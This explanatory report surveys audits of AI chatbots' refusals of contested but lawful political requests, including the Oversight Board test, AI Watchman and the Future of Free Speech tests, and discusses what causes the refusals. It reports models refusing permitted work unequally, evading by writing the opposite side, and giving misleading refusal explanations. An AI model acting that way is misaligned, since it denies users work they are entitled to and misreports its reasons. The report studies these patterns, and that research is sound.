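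The right weight may also differ between subjects. *DeAL* (2024) combined scores for helpfulness and harmlessness to guide a model as it wrote, without retraining it. Giving harmlessness half of the weight was enough to stop the model from explaining how to buy stolen goods, but an example involving neo-Nazism needed at least three-quarters. A developer that set one weight high enough for the harder case would give harmlessness more weight than the easier one needed, and might lose some harmless answers as a result. These are single examples, so they don't show how common or serious the problem is.

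Safety labels can thus teach a model to refuse contested requests, but whether they do depends on details that outsiders seldom see, such as the developer's instructions to raters. If the instructions reserve "unsafe" for things like threats and bomb recipes, a rater who dislikes the argument about divorce should still mark it safe. If they also count "offensive" content as unsafe, the label depends much more on the rater's taste. Han and colleagues say that expert annotators labelled safety violations for their reward model, but they don't explain how they settled disagreements. Nobody appears to have compared how often two otherwise identical models refuse when one is trained on averaged labels and the other on labels set by a one-objection rule.

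### Pressure from outside

Journalists, advertisers, business customers and governments complain to the company, as Senator Blackburn did about Gemma, and rarely rate individual answers. The company may respond by changing a written policy, adding a filter or collecting new training data.

A written policy can affect a model through the rewards used to train it. OpenAI says that when it designs rewards, it considers whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it agrees with the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. If OpenAI added a rule against discussing some subject, frank answers on that subject could score worse even if no user or rater had objected to one. A single complaint that led to such a rule could therefore have more effect than thousands of thumbs-downs.

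Filters work without retraining the language model. Meta's system for AI characters automatically rejects messages and replies that its safety classifiers flag as unsafe, and human reviewers can check characters that people report. A company can add or remove a filter quickly, and outsiders can sometimes detect one, as they did with ChatGPT's blocked names.

New training data is harder to detect. Nie and colleagues describe briefly training a model on pairs of better and worse answers as "a small patch for urgent safety and style fixes". A developer facing a bad headline could use the same method, writing a few hundred pairs in which the better answer declines to discuss the person in the news. The model might then decline more than the developer intended. If it was trained to avoid rumours about one senator, it might also avoid questions about how other senators voted. To an outsider, this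 would look the same as caution learned from raters.

Complaints that reach a model through outside pressure are the most like a heckler's veto, because the objector is usually not the requester and the developer's response can affect everyone who uses the model. But outside pressure doesn't always favour refusal. Kireyev points out that many companies build companion apps or customer-service bots on another company's model. These companies can lose users when the model refuses, and they can't adjust its refusals themselves, so they have good reason to ask the developer for fewer refusals.

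Other business customers may want more caution. A bank, for instance, might prefer an assistant that never talks about politics. If the developer lets the bank set that rule for its own assistant, the rule affects only the people using that assistant, and they can ask their political questions elsewhere. But training the shared model to suit the bank would restrict political discussion for everyone who uses the model.

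OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update and Meta's reports explain much about how rewards, filters and patches work, but they don't connect any particular rule to a complaint from an advertiser, customer or official. That omission is expected because they mainly cover training methods, and the companies may have said more elsewhere.

The weights are a more important omission, because the different kinds of complaint compete. When Han and colleagues raised the weight on Love reactions to 0.3, the model's helpfulness score fell by 16% and its safety score also fell. Meta published the weights for that experiment. OpenAI says the relative weighting of its rewards shapes how a model behaves, but it gives no numbers in its account of the update. Without figures like those X published for its feed, outsiders can't calculate how likely an "unsafe" label must be before ChatGPT learns to refuse.

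## Do language models refuse contested requests unequally?

Even without knowing these weights, outsiders can send a model many requests and count how often it refuses, which researchers call an *audit*. Several recent audits have found refusal disparities, some large. The disparities vary greatly between models, and some audits used requests that a model ought to refuse.

### How an audit works

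An auditor starts with *paired prompts*, requests identical except for one detail, such as the name of a king. If the model refuses one version more often, that detail is probably the reason, provided the two versions are alike in every other way that matters. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), for example, matches 58 political requests with 58 non-political ones of similar harmfulness. Without this matching, an auditor might attribute refusals to politics when the model was refusing because of harm.

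Because refusals are partly random, the auditor then sends each prompt several times. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) sent each of its photo-editing requests five times. Suppose a model refuses 40% of requests for a protest flyer, whichever king the flyer attacks. An auditor who asks once about each of two kings has a 48% chance (2 × 0.4 × 0.6) of seeing the model refuse one flyer and write the other, and could wrongly conclude that the model protects one of the kings. With 100 requests about each king, chance alone would produce a gap in refusal rates of more than 14 percentage points only about 5% of the time.

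Next, the auditor has to decide which responses are refusals. There are usually too many to read, so software classifies them and people check a sample. Small classification mistakes can hide a disparity. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models what should be done for people with mental health conditions, whom the prompts described as American or North Korean. Their original filter looked for phrases such as "I can't", typed with a straight apostrophe. It missed 20 refusals of North Korean prompts because one model had used a curly apostrophe. With the faulty filter, that model seemed to refuse North Korean prompts 1.15 times as often as American ones. The correct ratio was 1.76.

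### The Oversight Board's test

In March 2026, the Oversight Board sent seven prompts to ten models from six developers for a study it published that July. Two prompts asked for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether an authority had done a good job, whether to support it, and whether there were good reasons to protest against it. The last two asked for an argument justifying violence against the authority and a satirical limerick about such violence.

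The prompts covered ten jurisdictions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US either have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The Board called the first group restrictive and the second permissive. In each jurisdiction, the prompts named four targets: a leader, an office, an institution and the government as a whole. The Board repeated each request five times, which makes

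10 models × 7 prompts × 10 jurisdictions × 4 targets × 5 repeats = 14,000 requests

Technical failures removed 476 of these, leaving 13,524 responses.

Experts labelled 1,090 responses, which the team used to build a classifier for each prompt. They counted evasions as refusals, including a flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral. To check the classifiers, pairs of reviewers labelled 390 other responses without seeing how the classifiers had labelled them. The classifiers agreed with the reviewers 97% of the time, missing five refusals and wrongly labelling five other responses as refusals. Classification errors are therefore unlikely to explain a large gap.

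The models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive jurisdictions, compared with 14% for permissive ones. After adjusting for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions (95% confidence interval about 2.8 to 27). The interval is wide partly because the thousands of responses concern only ten jurisdictions.

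Refusal rates differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. The table gives the rates for eight models. The Board uses "Claude Sonnet 4" as shorthand for version 4.5.

| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
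| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The overall averages imply that the other two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, together refused about two-thirds of requests about restrictive jurisdictions and over two-fifths of those about permissive ones. Three of the ten models had almost no gap, including one that refused nearly a quarter of requests in both groups. One of Google's models had among the largest gaps, while another had none.

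### Which leaders the models protected

In all five repeats, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote flyers criticising Trump and King Charles III but refused to write them about the leaders of China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. It also refused four of the five flyers against President Erdogan of Turkey. In one of those refusals, it said it could not target any political figure, "regardless of country", but it did not apply that rule to Trump or Charles. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation of its refusal is not a reliable account of the cause.

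Whether a jurisdiction punishes criticism of its rulers is a useful but imperfect guide to whether a model will refuse. Among the restrictive jurisdictions, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Erdogan and none against the king of Cambodia. Taiwan, though permissive, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive jurisdictions.

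The Board argues that the refusals extend the reach of restrictive governments into free countries, for example to people in Brisbane who want to demonstrate against events in China. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, but the prompts didn't mention this. The flyer prompt also placed the protest in the country concerned, where handing out the flyer could be a crime and put people in danger. A model that refused that prompt might still help a protester in Brisbane. Testing this would require adding the protest's location to the prompt and comparing the refusal rates.

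The limerick prompt avoids this problem, because a limerick about a king can be read anywhere and the prompt doesn't mention a protest. Most models that refused any critical material refused flyers more often than limericks. The combined figure of 34% may therefore overstate how often a model would refuse someone only writing satire in a free country.

### Opinions and violence

The disparity disappeared when the Oversight Board asked for opinions. The models refused 41% of these requests in both groups of jurisdictions. Some, such as Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, rarely gave an opinion about anyone, while Grok 4 Fast and the DeepSeek models almost always did. Gemini 3 Flash would write a flyer against any leader but avoided saying whether the leader had done a good job.

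The opinions themselves did differ. Models were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. Many of the models that advised against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions seem to have been warning the user about danger instead of defending the government. Of the 232 responses that gave this advice, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the responses that advised against protesting in permissive jurisdictions.

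Overall, refusal rates for requests involving violence also did not differ significantly between restrictive jurisdictions (92%) and permissive ones (94%). Grok 4 Fast was an exception, refusing 89% of these requests for restrictive jurisdictions and 61% for permissive ones.

The study has limits besides the wording of the flyer prompt. The Board wrote all its prompts in English and chose the ten jurisdictions deliberately, so the averages don't describe the whole world. It reached the models through programming interfaces and turned off the cloud providers' optional safety filters, so people who use a chatbot app may get more refusals than the Board did. The Board also told every model to follow the user's instructions exactly, which may have made refusals rarer.

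### Are refusals becoming rarer?

Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt's think tank, The Future of Free Speech, has twice tested chatbots on controversial but lawful requests. In the first test, in February 2024, most chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts, according to an extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*. They often argued for one side of a dispute but refused to argue for the other.

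For the second test, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) sent 64 prompts to each of eight models in August and September 2025. The subjects included reparations for slavery, transgender athletes and whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. They asked for the arguments behind a view in 24 prompts and for a Facebook post promoting one in the other 40. They counted a response as a refusal if it contradicted the request, but not if it did what the user asked and added counterarguments.

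Refusals fell for all three companies that appeared in both tests:

| Developer | All prompts, 2024 | All prompts, 2025 | Facebook posts, 2024 | Facebook posts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 64% | 27% | 100% | 42% |
| Google | 54% | 9% | 67% | 15% |
| OpenAI | 29% | 20% | 44% | 32% |

The results for the two years are not quite comparable, because the researchers used more prompts in 2025 and some of the new ones may have been easier. They also sent each prompt only once, so chance could explain a small change such as OpenAI's, but is much less likely to explain Google's. By 2025 none of the three refused to give the arguments for a view. Their remaining refusals were all of requests for Facebook posts, which a user could publish directly.

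Among the other five models, xAI's Grok 4 refused nothing, and the Meta and Mistral models refused about 5% of prompts. DeepSeek's model refused 20% and Alibaba's 47%. Only these two Chinese models refused to explain the arguments for some views, always on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre or the treatment of Uyghurs.

A falling refusal rate can also mean that models evade requests more subtly. In a companion chapter to the test by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, the Princeton researchers Greene and Shapiro asked a GPT model and a DeepSeek model for social media posts on 19 issues. Neither model refused outright, but when asked for a post answering "no" to a question, each wrote one answering "yes" 22% of the time. When asked for a "yes" post, GPT wrote a "no" post 11% of the time and DeepSeek did so 13% of the time. An audit that counted only explicit refusals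 would have missed these cases. Users who wanted to argue against a proposal were about twice as likely to get a post for the wrong side as users who wanted to argue for it.

Newer tests confirm that refusal rates depend heavily on the model. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on requests that would shift power and found average refusal rates from 1.3% to 35.2%. Refusal rates also depend on the questions. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 refused only 5 of 420 politically framed items, split almost evenly between opposing directions. DeepSeek's V3.1 model had refused a fifth of the Future of Free Speech's prompts, which included requests about China and requests for publishable posts.

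A model that refuses less often does not necessarily treat people more equally. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested seven models on paired prompts about international conflicts and recorded how often each model fully refused only one prompt in a pair. GPT-OSS-120B fully refused 21% of prompts and Qwen3.5-122B fully refused 22%, but GPT-OSS-120B refused only one prompt in 3.8% of pairs, compared with 18% for Qwen3.5-122B. Qwen3.5-397B refused half as many prompts as GPT-OSS-120B, but it refused only one prompt in 12.2% of pairs.

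### Who asks, and in what language

A model can also treat the same request differently depending on who seems to be asking. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two small models to complete Wikipedia sentences, such as one about criticism of anarchism. Some prompts began with a short biography describing the user as a Black, white or Singaporean man. Others had no biography, and their instructions were written in standard English, African American English or Singaporean English.

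Qwen never refused. For Gemma, the other model, describing the user as Black rather than white raised the estimated chance of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points. But only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures to complete a sentence were explicit refusals, and users who said they were white received the most, 15. Most of the rest were evasions, such as requests for the full prompt, so Gemma may often have misunderstood the task instead of declining it. Even so, the task was worded the same way for all three biographies, so the larger number of failures for Black users is a real difference in service.

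Haq and Saldías also conclude that writing in dialect gets past the model's safety filters, but their counts give this less support. Gemma evaded 630 prompts from users who said they were Black, 116 with instructions in African American English, and 95 in standard English with no biography. Most of the drop from 630 therefore seems to come from leaving out the biography, not from the dialect. Singaporean English did produce fewer evasions (16) than standard English. The researchers wrote the dialect prompts themselves, with help from a language model, so real speakers might get different results.

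Switching languages can have a much larger effect. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models how they would vote on Swiss ballot proposals. Gemini refused 98% of the short prompts in German, but only 13% when the prompt included full background information. Its refusal rate in Romansh, a minority language, was 54%. Grok refused half or more of the longer French prompts and about a quarter of the German ones. Refusing to vote may be a reasonable policy for a chatbot, but it is hard to see why it should apply more strictly in French than in German.

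Researchers have found similar disparities in models that read images. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models*, studied how models identify gender and emotion in pictures, and whether the results change with the user's stated identity. A later version, *Refusal as Silence*, focuses on gender disparities in GPT-4V's refusals.

Refusal rates can also depend on the ethnicity of the person in a picture. *VISTA* (2026) asked six models to describe people from five ethnic groups. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65% of requests about Asian people and 49% of those about Middle Eastern people. Qwen2-VL refused 51% for Asian people and 35% for Black people. The other four models refused almost no requests, so their rates could not differ much between groups. Many of Qwen2-VL's refusals warned against judging people by their appearance. This is often good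 advice, but the model gave it inconsistently, since its refusal rates varied by group.

### Reclaimed slurs

Moderation software can block speech by the people it is supposed to protect, which Proebsting and colleagues (2025) call *identity-related speech suppression*. Reclaimed slurs are a difficult test for this software. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four AI systems built for moderation and four general-purpose language models on the 300 posts that Chance and colleagues had asked members of the affected communities to judge. It also tested the older Perspective API, which its owner is retiring.

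The systems' labels barely agreed with the majority view of the human judges. Overall agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the n-word, almost every system scored below 0. WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

These scores make the systems look somewhat worse than they are. Because the human judges often disagreed, even a perfect system could not match all of them. The researchers had also told the judges to suppose that each author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt gave the systems no context about the author. And WildGuard's developers designed it to check requests to a chatbot, not standalone posts. Still, a program that labelled every post "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time. Only two of the systems beat that, and only after the researchers added definitions to their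 prompts.

When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma, another moderation system, that reclaimed language was allowed, its average estimate of how likely a reclaimed post was to break the rules fell by 0.13. Its estimate for derogatory posts also fell, by 0.06. The system became more lenient but no better at distinguishing reclaimed posts from derogatory ones.

This audit measured labels, not chatbot refusals. If a developer uses such a labeling system to screen requests, it could block a Black writer who asks for help with dialogue in the language their friends and family speak, but Chance and Chang did not test this.

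### Whom models protect from hostile requests

Some auditors ask a model for material it should refuse. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 templates for hostile text and filled in each one with 41 different groups in turn, making 32,800 prompts. One prompt was a request for a blog post arguing that Pakistanis don't deserve good education or health care. They sent the prompts to GPT-4o, a Llama model, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with its safety filter on and off.

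The models most consistently refused to attack Jews, Muslims, Mexicans and transgender people. They were more willing to attack Americans, Canadians, French people, Taoists, men and heterosexuals. Some models were exceptions, such as GPT-4o, whose refusals did not differ significantly by gender.

A refusal here protects the group, so the disparity means that French people and Taoists get less protection from abuse than Jews or Muslims. The results are not evidence that the models silence speech about those two groups. Nobody loses a legitimate answer when a model declines to write that Mexicans are inferior. Such material is also not contested content if the developer's rules forbid it.

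The same caution could cause over-refusal if the model reacted to the name of a group instead of the hostility of the request. Kashif and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chehbouni and colleagues that tested this with harmless prompts on Llama 2, an older model. It refused far more often when the prompts contained names associated with Muslims than when they contained names associated with white people. The two findings come from different models and prompts, but together they suggest that a model that protects a group from abuse may sometimes also refuse innocent requests about it.

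### Why many bias tests miss refusals

Researchers who study bias usually look for stereotypes or insults in a model's answers. Many discard refusals first, because a reply like "I can't assist with that request" contains nothing to score. Discarding refusals can remove the disparity they are trying to find.

Suppose a model receives 100 requests about each of two groups. It refuses 10 requests about the first group and 60 about the second, and a tenth of its answers about each group are hostile. If a researcher discards the refusals, the hostility rate is 10% for both groups and the model looks fair. If the researcher instead counts refusals as harmless answers, the rate is 9% for the first group and 4% for the second, so the model seems to treat the second group better even though it refuses requests about that group six times as often.

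In one experiment by Kashif and colleagues, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. None of the seven automated bias tests they ran on these refusals identified the disparity. One test, which compares answers with a list of biased words, rated answers about North Koreans 2.16 times as biased as those about Americans when refusals were excluded, and 1.95 times as biased when they were included. Another word list, HurtLex, seemed to detect the disparity, but only because it contained "can" and therefore matched "I can't".

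A better word list would not solve this, because a polite refusal is usually unobjectionable on its own. The disparity appears only when someone compares how often each group is refused. Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend reporting refusal rates by group alongside any score for the answers. All the refusals in their study came from one small model, so the study shows how the tests fail but not how often they miss a disparity in widely used chatbots.

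Other recent studies show how easily refusals can drop out of the results. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that some models' refusal rates differed between the male and female versions of a request, then dropped ten requests so that every model had answered the same set. This was sensible for comparing writing styles, but it removed the difference in refusals from the main comparison. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids missing answers by using prompts that no model refused. Its method can detect bias in cautious models' answers but, by design, not unequal refusals.

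Political audits involve a similar choice. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports results both with refusals excluded and with each refusal scored as 5, the midpoint of its scale. The second method assumes that a user who gets an answer presenting both sides comes away with a neutral impression. It can make an unequal model look balanced. If a chatbot argued for a tax cut whenever asked but refused every request to argue against one, the refusals would count as centrist answers, even though opponents of the cut would have nothing to publish.

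## Do complaints cause the differences in refusal?

An audit can show that a chatbot refuses pamphlets about one king more often than pamphlets about another, but it can't show why. The developer may fear complaints from the first king's admirers. But it may also have its own rule against pamphlets about him, or be obeying his government. The model may have learned from text written under his censorship, or safety training may have made it react to certain words. Or the pamphlet may be more dangerous in one country than in the other.

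These explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Complaint pressure | Refusals rise with the number or power of the people who object, even if the request is legal and safe |
| Training text | Answers favour a government most in the language of its state media, and models trained on similar text behave alike |
| Company rules | A model treats all targets of the same kind of request alike |
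| Government demands | Developers under a government's control refuse the subjects it forbids, however the user words the request |
| Keywords | A model refuses harmless text that contains alarming words |
| Real risk | Refusals rise with the danger to the user or to other people |

Several explanations can be true at once. A senator's complaint might lead a company to write a rule, so finding a rule behind a refusal would not show that complaints played no part.

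### Government demands and training text

China offers the best evidence on government demands, because its law explicitly requires companies to restrict what their models write about politics (*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026). *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* describes an experiment with 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, identical except for the names, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place. Four models from Chinese companies refused 86% of the Chinese versions, 24% of the foreign ones and 28.5% of the invented ones. Four American models refused 23% of the Chinese versions and almost none of the others.

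The Chinese models also refused 54% of requests to organise support for a government, compared with 24% of requests that only expressed support. Complaints are unlikely to explain this difference, because few users would object to a rally in favour of their own government. A government that fears large gatherings might object, and the paper cites earlier research which found that Chinese censors focused on posts that could bring people together.

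Whether Chinese models refuse a request seems to depend more on its subject than on its wording. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that these models refused requests about the Tiananmen massacre however the researchers framed them, whereas Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more often as the requests became more intense. Phi-4's pattern is what one would expect from safety training, which is meant to stop harmful requests rather than whole subjects.

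A model can also refuse to criticise China because it is cautious about politics in general. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested for this with 50 factual criticisms of China. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of requests using these criticisms and 70% of requests using benign claims, so its refusals do not suggest a rule protecting China.

Chinese law explains less about why American models refuse requests about China, but their training text might contribute. Waight, Yang and colleagues found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that about 1.6% of the Chinese-language documents in a large public collection of training text matched media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. The share reached 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. After they trained Llama 2 further on only 6,400 documents of such media, its answers to questions in Chinese were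 more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

Waight and colleagues changed the text themselves, so their experiment shows that state media can make a model's answers more favourable, but they did not measure refusals. The effect could be larger in languages with less text online, such as Uyghur, where state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). Censorship also removes opposing views from the web. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) notes that Russia effectively criminalises public disagreement with the state's position on LGBT rights, so Russian web pages on the subject mostly give one view.

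Training text can't be the whole explanation, though. Google presumably trained Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on much the same web pages, yet only Pro refused to criticise restrictive governments in the Oversight Board's test. When *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* repeated its test of Chinese models in Chinese, the gap between the Chinese and foreign versions shrank from 62 percentage points to about 20. The models deflected more often in Chinese, for example by directing users to official channels, but the gap was still smaller when these deflections were counted. This is also hard to explain, because both state media and Chinese law should have their strongest effect in Chinese.

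A model can also inherit restrictions from another model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* notes that DeepSeek's R1 model passed on its censorship-like behaviour to smaller models that developers trained to imitate it. Those developers may not have received any government demands or complaints.

### Company rules and real danger

The Oversight Board found that models refused requests for political opinions just as often for permissive countries as for restrictive ones. A company rule against taking sides would produce this result, but such a rule may itself be a response to complaints. The Oversight Board thinks some developers probably trained their models to avoid political answers "that might invite accusations of bias". If so, those models treated all governments alike because their developers wanted to prevent complaints from every side.

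Some refusals are harder to attribute to a rule or a danger. The Board found unusually frequent refusals about Taiwan, where people can criticise the government legally and safely. Complaint pressure might explain this, because almost any statement about Taiwan can anger somebody. But a model could also have learned to treat the word "Taiwan" as a warning sign. When the subject is obscure, a model may also appear to refuse because it lacks information. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, notes that some apparent refusals were replies that the model had no information about the person.

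Real danger probably explains part of the difference in refusals between a protest flyer for Bangkok and one for London, but it can't explain why models respond so differently to the same request. *RefusalBench*, by Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic, tested 19 models on 141 biology research prompts in May 2026 and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. A more capable model might give more dangerous help, but a range this wide suggests that developers differ greatly in how much risk they accept.

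### AI Watchman

To find out whether refusals change after a wave of complaints, researchers need to send the same requests repeatedly. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system called AI Watchman that does this about every two weeks. They took 401 social issues from the topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They collected 3,121 English Wikipedia articles on these 421 issues and translated them into Chinese.

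The software prompts a model with "repeat after me", followed by the text of an article. It counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I can't repeat" or certain error messages. Dai and colleagues chose Wikipedia because its neutral tone leaves little besides the subject that could trigger a refusal. They used the same version of each article throughout, so edits to Wikipedia could not affect the results.

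They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot, as well as OpenAI's *moderation endpoint*, a separate filter that labels text as violent, sexual or otherwise unsuitable. The table shows how often each refused or flagged an article in summer 2025:

| System | All articles | Articles on the 20 issues censored in China |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |
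| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |

Government demands could explain DeepSeek's results. It gave mixed results over time for only seven articles in English and three in Chinese, compared with 173 for GPT-4.1. A fixed list of forbidden subjects would produce that consistency. The refusal rates leave out some evasions. When Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek in April 2025 to repeat an article on Taiwan, it instead wrote that Taiwan was an "inalienable part of China".

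The moderation endpoint's results look more like a reaction to alarming words. Violence was the listed reason for 81.5% of its flags, including one on a passage about the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. The endpoint also flagged descriptions of police dramas. People seem unlikely to have complained about these passages.

GPT-4.1 gave length as the reason for 69.8% of its refusals. Length may have mattered, but the model did not apply a consistent limit. It rejected an article on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long to repeat, yet it repeated longer articles more than 380 times. Dai and colleagues began shortening articles that models rejected as too long and retrying them, counting a refusal only if the model still declined.

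### Israel and abortion

Two sudden changes looked more like responses to outside pressure. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. Israel was at war in Gaza, and ceasefire talks were in the news. Each topic had about ten articles, so the rise probably represents four more refusals.

On 2 September, GPT-5 refused to repeat two articles that it had repeated before, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". This raised its refusal rate for abortion articles from 0% to 20%. Its refusals cited "potentially dangerous procedural details" and instructions about dosages. Texas legislators were debating a bill to let private citizens sue anyone who distributed abortion pills, and they passed it the next day. About a week later, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for abortion articles reached 30%.

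Since a model's answers vary by chance, Dai and colleagues sent four articles to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each:

| Article | Explicit refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|
| History of abortion | 100 |
| Abortion | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | 75 |
| Skilled worker, included for comparison | 0 |

In the other 12 attempts with "Abortion", the model evaded the request without openly refusing. GPT-4.1 had not refused "Anti-abortion movements" in two earlier rounds. If it had always refused that article 75% of the time, the chance of no refusal in both rounds would have been only about 6% (0.25 × 0.25). The repeated runs therefore support Dai and colleagues' conclusion that refusals about abortion probably increased.

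### Why the timing does not show the cause

AI Watchman tracks 52 categories of issues in five sets of results, which makes 260 trends. If each had a 1% chance of jumping for no important reason in any round, two or three would jump per round on average. The news nearly always includes something about abortion, Israel, immigration or guns, so an observer could often find an event to match a jump.

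A real change in a model can also have a cause unrelated to the news. GPT-5 was less than a month old when its abortion refusals began, and OpenAI may still have been adjusting it. An adjustment meant to stop the model from giving out drug doses could have affected "Medical abortion" even if nobody had complained about abortion.

The details also fit poorly with a deliberate response to pressure. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no rise in refusals about Israel, although a company worried about complaints would presumably have changed its newest model too. Metaxa and Engler (2026) report in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that GPT-5's abortion refusals returned to their earlier level a week later. If the Texas bill had worried OpenAI, it would have had more reason for caution after the bill passed. A short burst of complaints might explain a temporary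 rise in refusals, but outsiders don't know whether OpenAI received one.

Metaxa, who helped build AI Watchman, and Engler accept that such data "cannot prove a definitive causal link". Researchers could test the link more rigorously by predicting refusals in advance. Before the next vote on abortion pills, for example, they could name the articles they expect models to start refusing, and compare them with articles on medicines the bill doesn't cover. They would also need to know when complaints reached the company.

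### Companies under pressure

The evidence that complaints affect companies' decisions is better when a company explains what it did. In February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot for making pictures of people. It paused the feature three weeks later, after critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" for misrepresenting the race of historical figures (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* reports that House Republicans had also taken up the story. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a note that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias" (Michigan Public, 2024).

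In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), Google explained that it had trained the feature to show people of different ethnicities but had not allowed for requests where this made no sense. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless requests. Some of the complaints were therefore about refusals, but Google at first responded by refusing every request for a picture of a person. Someone who wanted a picture of a footballer lost the feature because of a dispute about historical figures. However, the pictures were inaccurate, so Google had a good reason to act regardless of who was angry.

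It is less clear why Google restricted what Gemini would say about the 2024 elections in the United States and India. Metaxa and Engler report that Google has since moved to a "both sides" approach to political questions, but they do not link either decision to a particular complaint. Google may have feared accusations of bias. It may also have feared that Gemini would harm voters by giving them the wrong polling date.

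Pressure can also reduce refusals. In February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office, OpenAI announced a new emphasis on "intellectual freedom" in its moderation policies, according to Dai and colleagues. On 23 July, the Trump administration said the federal government would sign contracts only for language models that were "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks later, and it refused less than a third as many Wikipedia articles as GPT-4.1.

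The two weeks between the July order and GPT-5's release were too short for the order to have influenced most of the model's training. The February policy could have helped make GPT-5 more permissive, as could users' dislike of refusals or OpenAI's decision to train it to give more partial answers. An order to be neutral also doesn't necessarily reduce refusals, since a developer can treat two sides equally by refusing both.

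Complaints can increase or reduce refusals, so a researcher testing their effect has to specify beforehand who is complaining, what they are complaining about and how much weight the developer gives them.

### An experiment with controlled complaints

Researchers could control the complaints, much as Waight and colleagues controlled the training text. They would train identical copies of an open model on the same requests, with the same reward for helpfulness, varying only who complains and how large the penalty for a complaint is.

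Suppose the requests ask for criticism of the mayors of two invented towns, Aldmere and Torvale. The researchers could divide the copies into three groups:

- In the Aldmere group, objectors complain about criticism of Aldmere's mayor.
- In the Torvale group, they complain about criticism of Torvale's mayor.
- In the random group, the same number of complaints falls on answers chosen by chance, to show whether complaints simply make a model more cautious about everything.

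Each group would include copies with a small penalty and copies with a large one, and some further copies would have no penalty. Because training is partly random, the researchers should train at least five copies of each kind, which makes

(3 groups × 2 penalties + 1 without a penalty) × 5 = 35 models

They would then send every model paired prompts, such as requests for a flyer criticising each mayor, and count evasions as refusals. Suppose that the Aldmere group refuses 30% of flyers about Aldmere's mayor and 10% of those about Torvale's, while the Torvale group refuses 12% and 28%. Aldmere's mayor gets 20 percentage points more protection in one group and 16 points less in the other. The average effect of the complaints is

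(20 + 16) ÷ 2 = 18 percentage points

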